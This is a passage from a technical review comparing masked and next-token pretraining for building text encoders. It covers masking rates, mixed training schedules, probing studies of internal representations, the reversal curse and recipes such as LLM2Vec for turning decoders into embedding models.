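The masked models came in four versions, with 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of the tokens hidden. A higher rate gives more predictions per text but leaves less context for each one. The effect depended on the task:

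| Masking rate | Question answering, 210M | 610M | 1B | Retrieval, 210M | 610M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51.7 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| 30% | 51.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| 40% | 49.4 | 62.8 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| 50% | 48.7 | 64.0 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 79.6 | 82.0 |

Retrieval improved with more masking at every model size, gaining 2.3 to 2.8 points from the lowest masking rate to the highest. Question answering got steadily worse with more masking in the smallest models, but in the two larger sizes it was worst at 30 percent and better at lower and higher rates.

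Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues describe that last pattern as a U-shaped curve, but the dip may come from two unlucky pretraining runs. Each combination of size and rate had only one pretraining run, and the five random seeds varied only the fine-tuning. The 30 percent models at 610M and 1B also had the lowest classification averages among models of their size. The rate mattered less for classification and tagging, where scores differed by at most 1.2 points across rates at any size.

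Still, the choice of masking rate changed question-answering scores by 8.3 points at 1B, so a comparison between masked and next-token training can depend heavily on which masked model is used. The next-token model trailed the masked models on classification and question answering at every masking rate. On retrieval, the 610M and 1B next-token models came within a point of the masked models trained with 20 percent of tokens hidden.

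### Next-token training first, masked training second

If next-token training learns faster at the start and masked training ends up higher, using them in that order might work well. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this at 610M parameters. They split a fixed training budget between the two objectives and switched the attention mask along with the objective. The most reliable split was a quarter next-token training followed by three quarters masked training. With the full budget of 100 billion tokens, this split scored 87.9 on classification (compared with 87.0 for masked training alone), 93.1 on tagging (92.2), 67.8 on question answering (62.8) and 79.9 on retrieval (79.6).

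The masked baseline in this test was trained with 40 percent of its tokens hidden, but at 610M parameters other rates worked better for three of the four kinds of task. The mixed schedule leads the best masked model for each kind by 0.3 points on classification, tagging and retrieval, and by 2.8 points on question answering. These leads are small for a comparison of single pretraining runs. The mixed schedule might also do better at another rate, although models that switched to masked training late were less sensitive to the rate than models that used it throughout.

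Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, repeated the test in Turkish with a 149-million-parameter model, 10,000 training steps and the same 25 to 75 split. With simple classifiers on the frozen vectors, the mixed schedule scored 79.2 and masked training alone scored 78.6, which is practically a tie. In search with the raw vectors, the mixed schedule put a right passage in the top ten for 26.3 percent of queries, compared with 9.9 percent for masked training alone. The difference is large even for a single run, but both numbers are low because neither model had been fine-tuned for search, as developers would normally do first.

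In a second experiment, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues started from finished 610M models, with 100 billion tokens of either objective behind them, and gave both more masked training:

| Added masked training (billion tokens) | First 100 billion tokens | Classification | Tagging | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | next-token | 85.4 | 92.9 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| 4.7 | masked | 87.1 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 80.4 |
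| 28 | next-token | 87.8 | 92.8 | 63.2 | 80.3 |
| 28 | masked | 87.6 | 92.3 | 66.6 | 79.9 |
| 52 | next-token | 88.4 | 92.7 | 66.6 | 80.7 |
| 52 | masked | 87.5 | 92.1 | 67.7 | 80.5 |

After 52 billion tokens, the model that began with next-token prediction scored 0.9 points higher on classification, 0.6 higher on tagging, about the same on retrieval, and 1.0 lower on question answering. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that adapting an existing next-token model is currently the best way to get a strong encoder.

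### Why the two studies disagree about switching

In Ettin, after about the same amount of masked training, the converted decoder scored 3.7 points below the encoder on MNLI at 400M parameters. In the other study, the model that started with next-token prediction scored 0.7 points higher on MNLI (84.0 to 83.3).

Weller and colleagues suggest that the opposing result comes from training on only 100 billion tokens. At that scale, a model gains a lot from an objective that scores every token, but by 2 trillion tokens the masked model has caught up.

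The two experiments differ in more than the length of the first stage, however:

| | Ettin | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training first | 2 trillion tokens | 100 billion |
| Masked training added | 50 billion | 52 billion |
| Added training relative to the first stage | 2.5% | 52% |
| Share of tokens hidden | 15% | 40% |
| Scored predictions in the added stage | about 7.5 billion | about 21 billion |
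| Compared with | an encoder with no added training | a masked model with equal added training |

The last row strengthens Ettin's result, because the converted decoder did worse than an encoder trained on less text. The other rows all make Ettin's conversion a weaker treatment, because the decoder started with twenty times as much next-token training, which could have helped or hindered the conversion, and then made about a third as many masked predictions.

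In their 4.7-billion-token runs, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a similarly small amount of added training, just under 5 percent of the first stage. The model that started with next-token prediction then trailed by 1.7 points on classification, 1.9 on retrieval and 15.7 on question answering. So within one study, starting with next-token prediction gives worse results when the second stage is short and about as good or better results when it is longer. The length of the second stage therefore accounts for much of the disagreement without any appeal to data efficiency. It doesn't account for all of it, because even the small amount of added training raised MNLI scores by 2.7 points, while Ettin's larger amount didn't raise them at all.

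Weller and colleagues' explanation makes a prediction that the fixed-budget runs can test. If the benefit of starting with next-token prediction is only a head start, it should shrink as the total budget grows. The table gives the gain from spending the first quarter of the budget on next-token training, compared with masked training throughout:

| Test | 28 billion tokens | 52 billion | 100 billion |
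|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Tagging | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Question answering | +2.3 | +3.0 | +5.0 |
| SQuAD alone | +3.4 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| Retrieval | +5.0 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

On retrieval, the gain almost disappears by 52 billion tokens, as we would expect if it came from a head start. On SQuAD, it falls by more than half. The growing gain in question answering comes mostly from ReCoRD, where scores varied widely between runs. But the gains on classification and tagging show no sign of shrinking, which a head start alone would not explain. The budgets also span less than a factor of four, and Ettin's is twenty times larger than the largest of them, so we can't extrapolate from them with much confidence.

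Evidence from other groups doesn't settle the matter either. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) found that a next-token phase helped even encoders that had already finished a full masked pretraining, so a small initial budget can't explain the benefit. However, their models were learning biomedical text, and the budget for that new material was small.

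In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) trained encoders and decoders from scratch in Japanese and English. The models had 0.5 or 1 billion parameters and saw only 10 to 20 billion tokens, the range in which next-token models were ahead on retrieval in the 610M checkpoints. They then trained every model at length for search and sentence similarity, using bidirectional attention and batches of up to 4,096 examples. The encoder had the higher average in all four pairings of language and size, by 1.5 to 4.9 points. In Japanese retrieval at 0.5 billion parameters, it led by 10.9 points.

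The early lead of next-token models may therefore depend on the brief fine-tuning that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used, which lasted at most 1,000 steps with 32 examples each. The encoders and decoders in the Japanese and English study also differ in some details of their layers, so the comparison is only approximate. However, Okada and colleagues tried three decoder designs, and none beat the encoder on average.

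The same study suggests why both sides can be right in practice. A decoder pretrained on 10 trillion tokens beat the small-budget encoder of the same size in all four pairings, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Few encoders have had that much pretraining, so a developer who can download such a decoder has a good reason to convert it into an encoder. But these results don't show which objective would have been better for the same 10 trillion tokens.

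Training a model on Ettin's 2 trillion tokens, with next-token prediction for the first quarter and masked prediction for the rest, would decide the original question, but this experiment is missing. Ettin's conversions came after pretraining, with a second stage one fortieth as long as the first. They are evidence against a short conversion at the end, but they provide little evidence about a mixed schedule planned from the start.

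### The cost of an unfamiliar attention mask

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with bidirectional attention. The masked models had been pretrained that way, but the next-token models had not, and they had at most 32,000 examples to adapt. In Artetxe and colleagues' experiments, the same switch lowered a next-token model's score by more than 8 points, though other groups found no loss or even a gain. The switch could therefore account for some of the apparent deficit of next-token pretraining.

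There is reason to doubt the MNLI scores. The masked model led the next-token model by 4.2 points at 210M, 7.1 at 610M and 12.5 at 1B. In Ettin, the lead was never more than 3.6 points. In two studies that kept the causal mask when fine-tuning next-token models, it was 1.8 points (the BERT ablation) and 1.1 points (Artetxe and colleagues' largest models). The next-token model's MNLI score also fell from 75.5 at 610M to 71.9 at 1B, while its score on the sentiment task SST-2 rose from 91.1 to 92.5. It is hard to see why a larger model with the same training would be worse at judging whether one sentence implies another, unless something went wrong in fine-tuning.

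In *BidirLM*, a later study by some of the same researchers, Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026) took two models already trained on next-token prediction, Gemma3-270M and Qwen3-0.6B, and turned on bidirectional attention only for fine-tuning. Tagging and retrieval improved, but scores fell on XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, and on Seahorse, which involves rating summaries. If this switch affected the 610M and 1B models in the same way, it made them look worse at sentence classification than they were, and better at tagging and retrieval.

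Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' next-token models could read context from both sides during fine-tuning, so the tie on tagging shows only that a model can learn to use later words for tagging without having done so in pretraining. It doesn't establish that tagging depends less on context from both sides, as they suggest.

By contrast, *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that, for models built from Google's Gemma decoders, fine-tuning with bidirectional attention beat fine-tuning with causal attention on most GLUE tasks. The effect of switching from causal to bidirectional attention evidently varies with the model and the fine-tuning procedure. Neither study used the checkpoints in question.

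The 7.1-point MNLI gap at 610M can be roughly broken down in two ways. If Ettin's 3.1-point gap at 400M is what to expect when fine-tuning goes well, the unfamiliar mask and the short fine-tuning would together account for the remaining 4.0 points, a little over half. The second estimate uses the runs with 4.7 billion tokens of added masked training, which should be plenty for a model to get used to a new mask. Those runs narrowed the gap to 4.7 points, so the mask would account for at most 2.4 points, or about a third. That figure also includes the effect of anything else the model learned from masked prediction.

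The attention mask does not explain the gap on SQuAD well. Bidirectional attention should help most on that dataset, but the next-token model was 8.3 points behind even when fine-tuned with it, and still 4.4 points behind after the 4.7 billion tokens of masked training. Fine-tuning the released next-token checkpoints again with their original causal mask would directly measure how much switching to bidirectional attention lowers scores on all twelve datasets.

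## What differs inside the trained models

Benchmark scores show that the pretraining objective affects what a model does well, but not what it changes in the network. To study those changes, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as part of speech, from a frozen model's vectors. They can also measure how similar two models' vectors are. Both methods are correlational. They can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it or which part of training put it there. To test that, researchers have to intervene, for example by freezing some layers or blocking part of the training signal.

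### Comparisons layer by layer

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer transformers on the same text from the same starting weights, with either next-token or masked prediction. They estimated how much information each layer's vectors carry about the token at their own position. In the next-token model, this information declined from layer to layer while information about the following token built up. In the masked model, it declined at first, as the vectors incorporated context, and recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the token at that position.

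The top layers of a next-token model have discarded much of their information about the current and earlier words, and they have no access to the later ones. Voita and colleagues suggested that this is why masked training produces better vectors for other tasks. Their hypothesis is based on correlations, and the masked and next-token models they compared also differed in their attention masks.

They did test one difference by intervening. They measured a word's influence on other words' vectors by stopping other positions from attending to it. Rare words had an extreme influence in the next-token model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When they trained a next-token model with 10 percent of its input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. This difference therefore seems to come from the damaged input in masked training rather than from what the model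 predicts.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the directions of word vectors in the released BERT and GPT-2 models. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For random pairs of words in GPT-2, it averaged about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Words from the same sentence were more similar than random pairs in BERT, but not in GPT-2. The two models also had different training text and vocabularies, so the objective may not be the cause.

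### Why next-token models learn more than the next token needs

A next-token model can keep information that doesn't help it predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why. It calls a feature useless at some position if an optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, knowing that "keys" is plural hardly helps to predict "to", but it helps to predict "are".

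Training changes the parameters according to the gradient, which gives the effect of each parameter on the loss. For the vector at any position and layer, Rofin and colleagues split the gradient into three parts that add up exactly to the whole:

- Direct learning comes from the loss on the next token, through this vector.
- Pre-caching comes from the losses on later tokens, because later positions attend to this vector. The loss on "are" can train the vector at "keys" to hold the plural.
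- Circuit sharing comes from paths that bypass this vector. The network uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns to detect plurals from sentences like "The keys are", it will also detect them in "The keys to".

They tested these mechanisms by removing them. They removed pre-caching with "myopic" training, in which later positions can still read earlier vectors, but the losses at later positions cannot change how the network computes those vectors. To remove circuit sharing, they gave early and late positions separate parameters.

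They also developed a way to assign credit without removing anything. A probe on the finished model finds the direction $w$ that represents a feature. They then repeat the training run with the same random seed and data, and track the mismatch

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle w, r_\theta \rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*} \rangle\right)^2$$

where $r_\theta$ is the vector in the partly trained model and $r_{\theta^*}$ the same vector in the finished one. At each step they calculate how much each part of the gradient reduces $R$, and add up the results over the whole run.

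They applied this to a network that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Squares that do not affect which moves are legal next are useless for the prediction. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for each part's contribution to representing a square:

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
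| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The network also learned the useless squares, through pre-caching and especially circuit sharing. Without a clear contribution from direct learning, it represented them less well than the useful squares, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

In small models trained on simple children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 (perplexity from about 13 to 27). Yet probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from myopic and ordinary models. Simple syntax can therefore develop without pre-caching, although good text prediction requires it. Myopic models failed altogether on an artificial task that needs one layer to prepare information for the next.

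Large models are too expensive to retrain like this. Rofin and colleagues instead switched off individual features in Google's Gemma 2 and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features with an unusually large or small effect on later predictions were more often related to code and other formal text. Because the experiment intervened on a finished model, it gives only indirect evidence of how the features arose.

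Pre-caching has a limit that matters for encoding. No later position attends to the last layer's vectors, so the losses on later tokens cannot shape them through attention, and their only direct training signal comes from predicting the next token.

### Giving the vectors a target of their own

In *NITP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a training signal for the last-layer vectors. They argue that many different vectors lead to almost the same token probabilities, so the next-token loss leaves much of each vector unconstrained. In their ordinary next-token models, the vectors came to occupy fewer dimensions and point in more similar directions during training, the same crowding that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2.

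Their method, Next Implicit Token Prediction, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a second prediction task. In "Heavy rain flooded the valley", the last-layer vector at "rain" must predict the token "flooded" and also the vector that an early layer computes at "flooded". The combined loss at position $t$ is

$$L_t = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_t) + \lambda \left(1 - \cos\left(P(h_t), z_{t+1}\right)\right)$$

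where $h_t$ is the last-layer vector, $z_{t+1}$ is the early-layer vector of the next token, and $\lambda$ is about 1. $P$ is a small network that they discard after training. The target comes from a layer about a fifth of the way up, so it already reflects some context. Training treats it as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by changing the target. The extra computation is about 2 percent of the training cost.

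The table shows average scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The averages cover seven benchmarks for the dense models and thirteen for the mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Next-token prediction | With the added target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B dense | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| 2B dense | 31.9 | 33.7 |
| 3B dense | 37.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.9B mixture-of-experts | 26.7 | 27.5 |
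| 3B mixture-of-experts | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| 9B mixture-of-experts | 40.3 | 42.9 |

The 9B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, rose from 15.3 to 21.0. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, but the average score rose for all six models.

They also tested encoding directly by averaging the last-layer vectors of the 3B mixture-of-experts model and using them, without fine-tuning, on 25 tasks from MTEB. The added target raised the average score from 39.2 to 41.6 and improved 23 of the 25 scores. The models with and without the target had the same next-token loss on held-out text (2.006), so two models can predict text equally well and still differ in how useful their vectors are.

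Having to predict the content of the next vector seems to matter more than reducing crowding. On a set of five benchmarks, the 3B mixture-of-experts model averaged 21.1 with next-token prediction alone and 23.6 with the added target. It averaged 20.8 with a penalty that only pushed the vectors apart, and 18.8 when it matched the early-layer vector at the same position instead of the next one.

### What a spell of next-token training leaves behind

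If the next-token loss constrains the last layer so loosely, it is surprising that Touchent and de la Clergerie could improve encoders with it. They started from ModernBERT and its French counterpart, ModernCamemBERT, which had both finished masked pretraining. They trained them on biomedical text with next-token prediction and a causal mask, then returned to masked prediction and bidirectional attention for a tenth as many tokens. The comparison models used masked prediction throughout, on the same text. The scores are averages over 8 French and 11 English biomedical tasks:

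| Language and size | Tokens before the final masked phase | Masked throughout | With next-token phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 150M | 10 billion | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| French, 350M | 25 billion | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| English, 150M | 10 billion | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| English, 150M | 50 billion | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| English, 350M | 50 billion | 77.9 | 78.7 |

Before rounding, the French gains are 1.2 to 2.8 points and the English gains 0.3 to 0.8. Touchent and de la Clergerie think the English gains are smaller because ModernBERT had probably already seen biomedical text in pretraining, whereas ModernCamemBERT had not.

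Comparing the models' vectors layer by layer showed where the two kinds of training had different effects. The baseline was the difference between two masked models that differed only in their random seeds. In the lowest eight layers, the next-token phase produced a difference 5 to 44 times as large as the baseline, while in the middle and upper layers it was close to the baseline. The difference persisted after a masked phase about as long as the next-token phase.

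That is a correlation, so to test for causation they froze a block of layers in the 22-layer French model during one phase while the rest of the network trained as usual.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Masked throughout | 58.9 |
| Next-token phase, nothing frozen | 61.6 |
| Lowest eight layers frozen in the next-token phase | 59.3 |
| Middle seven layers frozen in the next-token phase | 61.2 |
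| Lowest eight layers frozen in the final masked phase | 61.2 |

Freezing the low layers during next-token training removed most of the gain, and the rest could be due to chance. Freezing the middle layers lowered the score by only 0.4 points. The gain therefore depends on changes to the low layers during that training.

Those changes to the low layers are not enough on their own. On one task, a simple classifier scored 32.8 with the masked model's frozen vectors and 39.9 with the other model's. Copying the other model's low layers into the masked model reduced the score to 31.9, while copying the middle layers raised it to 35.3. The upper layers apparently have to adapt to the changed low layers before the model benefits.

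Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the effect to dense supervision: next-token prediction scores every token, while their masked training scored 30 percent in its main phase. The freezing experiment shows which layers had to change, but not that the number of scored tokens caused the change, because the next-token phase also used a different attention mask that removed the context to the right. A next-token phase with a loss on only 30 percent of the tokens would test the explanation. The study also has no masked run with the low layers frozen, which would show whether any training on biomedical text depends on those layers.

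Their other evidence for dense supervision is a probe. They inserted a medical fact into documents of 512 to 8,192 tokens and trained a classifier to detect it from a single frozen vector for the document. Accuracy was 62.2 percent when training included the next-token phase and 51.6 percent when it didn't, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The gain was largest when the fact was in the middle of the document. This is consistent with the idea that a loss at every position helps the model encode the whole text, but the probe doesn't rule out other causes.

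### Facts that work in only one direction

The objective also affects which facts a model can recall from its weights. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For facts written in this order, the model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description 0.1 percent of the time when prompted with the name. For facts trained with the name first, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name when prompted with the description.

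The same models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the failure is in recalling what they learned in training. Next-token training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after A, but not A after B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gave early evidence that the objective matters. GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, got about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama got none right, though the two models also differ in other ways.

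Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared next-token and masked training with a hybrid, masked-context training. In the hybrid, a next-token model reads a copy of the sentence with gaps in it, followed by the complete sentence, and the loss covers only the complete one. If A is missing from the first copy, the model has to predict A after reading "is B". The test facts appeared in training only as "A is B", while many other facts appeared in both orders. The table shows how often the models recalled A from B:

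| Test | Next-token | Masked | Masked-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

On the last two tests, the masked model was the larger BERT and the others were 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, so the gap between masked and masked-context training may not come from the objective.

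In experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues, a model could recall only what it had been trained to predict. Training the masked model to predict A from B closed the gap with next-token training. When the researchers never hid A, so that the model never had to make that prediction, accuracy fell to zero on all three tests, even though the model still had bidirectional attention and could read A and B together. A masked model that always saw B and never had to predict it also scored zero, even on the forward question.

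They then asked whether a successful model stores one entry that it can use in both directions or a separate entry for each direction. At the point where the model produces its answer, the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe also could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from a step to some other fact. The other fact was an unrelated one in masked-context training and one about the same subject in masked training. They conclude that the models probably store two separate entries.

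This evidence is correlational, and the probe would miss a nonlinear link between the two directions. The comparison is also biased towards the paper's conclusion. The model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so the vectors at that point would probably differ even if both answers came from a shared store.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that masked training leaves something unexplained. It teaches the model to fill "___ is B", but the reverse question has the form "B is ___". In a masked model with one layer, the score for answer A at a blank in position $i$ is

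$$z_A = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, Y_{A, x_k}$$

where $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the attention weight from the blank to position $k$, and $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly the token B supports the answer A. Training on "___ is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$. This number does not depend on where B stands, so "B is ___" can use it too. The support that A gives to B is a different number, $Y_{B,A}$. In this simple model there are indeed two one-way entries, but each of them works in either word order.

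The argument requires a position encoding that affects only the attention weights. RoPE and ALiBi, two common methods, meet this condition. BERT's learned position vectors do not, because they are added to the token vectors and so change the evidence that B provides. Jeon and colleagues tested this by changing only the position encoding in a one-layer masked model trained without any reversed examples:

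| Position encoding | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Forward accuracy was above 97 percent in every case, but a one-layer next-token model scored zero in reverse. So the objective makes the reverse answer learnable, but the architecture strongly affects whether the model can use it in a new word order. BERT did much better in the experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues, perhaps because its training included other facts in both orders.

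Next-token training does not make the reversal curse inevitable either. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences don't state whom Alice married, yet the share of correct reversals by a 1-billion-parameter model rose from almost zero to as much as 50 percent.

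Ma and colleagues explain this with a one-layer next-token model. Training on forward facts alone strengthens the weights from each A to its B, but leaves the weights from each B to every possible A equal. The added sentences strengthen the weights from each name to itself. Gradient descent tends towards the simplest weight matrix that fits all the data, in which each B has larger weights to its own A than to the other candidates. The proof assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which real models do only approximately. This recipe requires the model to predict A, as Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary, but never from B.

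## Turning next-token models into text encoders

A text-embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. Many leading embedding models began as next-token models, even though masked training with bidirectional attention gives better search models in comparisons with equal data and model size. On 30 March 2026, KaLM-Gemma3-12B, which builds on Google's next-token model Gemma 3, led the multilingual version of the embedding benchmark MTEB. NVIDIA's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, an earlier leader among open models, builds on Meta's Llama (*Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B Model Tops the Multilingual Text Retrieval Leaderboard*).

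The two facts are compatible because developers retrain a next-token model before using it for search. They can also start from a model that has had much more pretraining. Qwen3-0.6B, a common starting point, was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, about eighteen times as many as most of the Ettin encoders.

### Removing the mask and retraining

BehnamGhader and colleagues published the best-known conversion recipe, LLM2Vec, in 2024. They applied it to four next-token models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

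The recipe starts by removing the causal mask, so that every position can attend to every other. This step changes no weights, and it makes most models worse at encoding text. Llama 3's average MTEB score fell from 44.0 to 30.6 because its layers had never been trained to use information from later tokens.

The exception was Mistral-7B, whose average rose from 42.5 to 46.9. Removing the causal mask hardly changed its internal vectors, but it changed those of Llama 2 and the 1.3-billion-parameter model in almost every layer. BehnamGhader and colleagues suspect that Mistral's developers used some bidirectional attention in pretraining, perhaps through prefix language modelling, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

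BehnamGhader and colleagues then trained the models on masked next-token prediction (MNTP), using an underscore as the mask because the models have no mask token. They trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 32 Wikipedia passages and used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. This took 100 minutes on one graphics processor for the larger models. They chose Wikipedia because the models had presumably been trained on it already, so this phase would teach them to use later tokens rather than teach them new facts.

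After these two steps, the vector at each position works well for tagging. With a simple classifier on the frozen vectors, MNTP improved phrase marking by 4 to 5 percent over the causal versions. The causal versions already beat DeBERTa-v3-large, a strong encoder-only model, but they were much larger and were trained on more text.

### Contrastive training and pooling

Search needs one vector per text, and neither objective trains a model to produce one. Contrastive training does. It takes a text $q$, a matching text $p$ and several non-matching texts $n_j$, and rewards the model for making $q$ more similar to $p$ than to the others. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

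$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(q,n_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature, often 0.05. It is the same cross-entropy as in token prediction, except that the model picks the right text from a list instead of the right token from a vocabulary.

Suppose a query about flood damage has a similarity of 0.8 with the right passage, 0.7 with a passage about flood insurance and 0.3 with a recipe. Dividing by a temperature of 0.05 gives 16, 14 and 6. The right passage then gets a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. The insurance passage gets almost all of the remaining probability, so training pushes it away from the query about 3,000 times as strongly as the recipe. With a temperature of 1, the push would be only 1.5 times as strong. Developers therefore search for "hard negatives", passages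 that look relevant but are not. The matching passages of the other queries in the batch also serve as negatives, and they don't have to be encoded again.

The matching pairs can come from labelled data, such as search queries with their answers. LLM2Vec's third step needs no labels. It runs the same sentence through the network twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and treats the two resulting vectors as a match.

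Pooling turns the vectors at all positions into one. Mean pooling averages them, and last-token pooling takes only the final one. Weighted mean pooling, an option for causal models, gives later positions more weight because their vectors draw on more of the text. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that mean pooling worked best for their converted models. For causal models without contrastive training, weighted mean pooling worked better than last-token pooling. Developers of causal embedding models still tend to use the last token, perhaps because contrastive training can make its vector summarise the text.

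### What LLM2Vec gained

The table shows averages over the 56 MTEB datasets. The models in the last two columns then had supervised contrastive training on a public collection of about 1.5 million examples.

| Model | Causal | With MNTP | With MNTP and unlabelled contrastive training | Causal, then supervised | With MNTP, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 35.1 | 41.4 | 49.4 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
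| Llama 2 7B | 44.5 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 63.0 | 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 49.4 | 56.8 | 63.2 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.0 | 48.8 | 56.2 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

Without labelled data, converting the models by removing the causal mask and training with MNTP added 1.2 to 7.0 points, and contrastive training added another 7.4 to 9.7. Supervised contrastive training raised every model's score above 60, converted or not, and conversion then added only 1.1 to 1.6 points. It helped clustering most, by 3.3 to 4.7 points, and retrieval by 0.3 to 1.2.

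For embeddings of whole texts, most of the improvement comes from contrastive training. The small remaining gain could come from the converted models' different mask, different pooling or extra phase of training. BehnamGhader and colleagues did not give the causal models a matching phase of next-token training on Wikipedia.

### The 2026 recipe

Many developers have since dropped MNTP and go straight to contrastive training, either with bidirectional attention, as NVIDIA did for NV-Embed, or with the causal mask kept, as Alibaba did for Qwen3 Embedding. In the BidirLM paper, Boizard and colleagues tested how skipping MNTP affects performance. They compared five versions each of Gemma3-270M and Qwen3-0.6B: the original, one with the mask removed only for fine-tuning, one with MNTP, one with contrastive training, and one with MNTP followed by contrastive training. The MNTP phase used 10 billion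 tokens of English text, and the contrastive phase used 3 million examples.

Removing the mask only for fine-tuning had mixed results. Adding MNTP improved results on every task. On XNLI, the multilingual version of MNLI, the gains were 0.8 points for Gemma and 2.7 for Qwen. On Seahorse, which involves rating summaries, they were 9.0 and 8.4. On MTEB, which uses the vectors with little or no further training, contrastive training beat MNTP by more than 13 points. But contrastive training alone gave poorer results on XNLI and Seahorse after fine-tuning. Using both phases matched or beat using either one alone on all tasks.

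Contrastive-only models can do so well on leaderboards because MTEB mostly measures what contrastive training teaches directly. Masked training helps when someone fine-tunes the whole network for classification or rating, a setting MTEB does not test.

Boizard and colleagues also compared MNTP with ordinary masked prediction. MNTP had the higher average at every masking rate from 10 to 40 percent, which supports the idea that a next-token model adapts more easily when each vector still predicts the next token. MNTP worked best at a masking rate of 30 percent for Qwen and 40 percent for Gemma. Ettin's converted decoders, which did not improve on MNLI, were trained with only 15 percent of tokens masked, so a higher rate might have helped them.

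More masked training sometimes made the converted models worse. When Boizard and colleagues extended MNTP from 10 to 30 billion tokens of English, Gemma's score fell 7.0 points on Arabic search, and Qwen's fell 1.5 on checking mathematical solutions and 2.0 on code search. They reduced these losses by replacing 20 percent of the English text with other languages, mathematics and code, or by averaging each weight of the converted model with the same weight in the original causal model. Weighting the two models equally worked best and recovered about 4 points in mathematics for Qwen and 6 in Arabic and code for Gemma.

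Surprisingly, averaging the weights of a bidirectional model and a causal one can produce a working encoder, apparently because conversion changes the weights very little. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after conversion was 0.97 for Qwen and 0.78 for Gemma. The 10 billion tokens of MNTP also amount to only 0.03 percent of Qwen's pretraining and 0.17 percent of Gemma's. Most of these encoders' language ability must therefore come from next-token prediction, and the masked phase mainly trains them to apply it in both directions.

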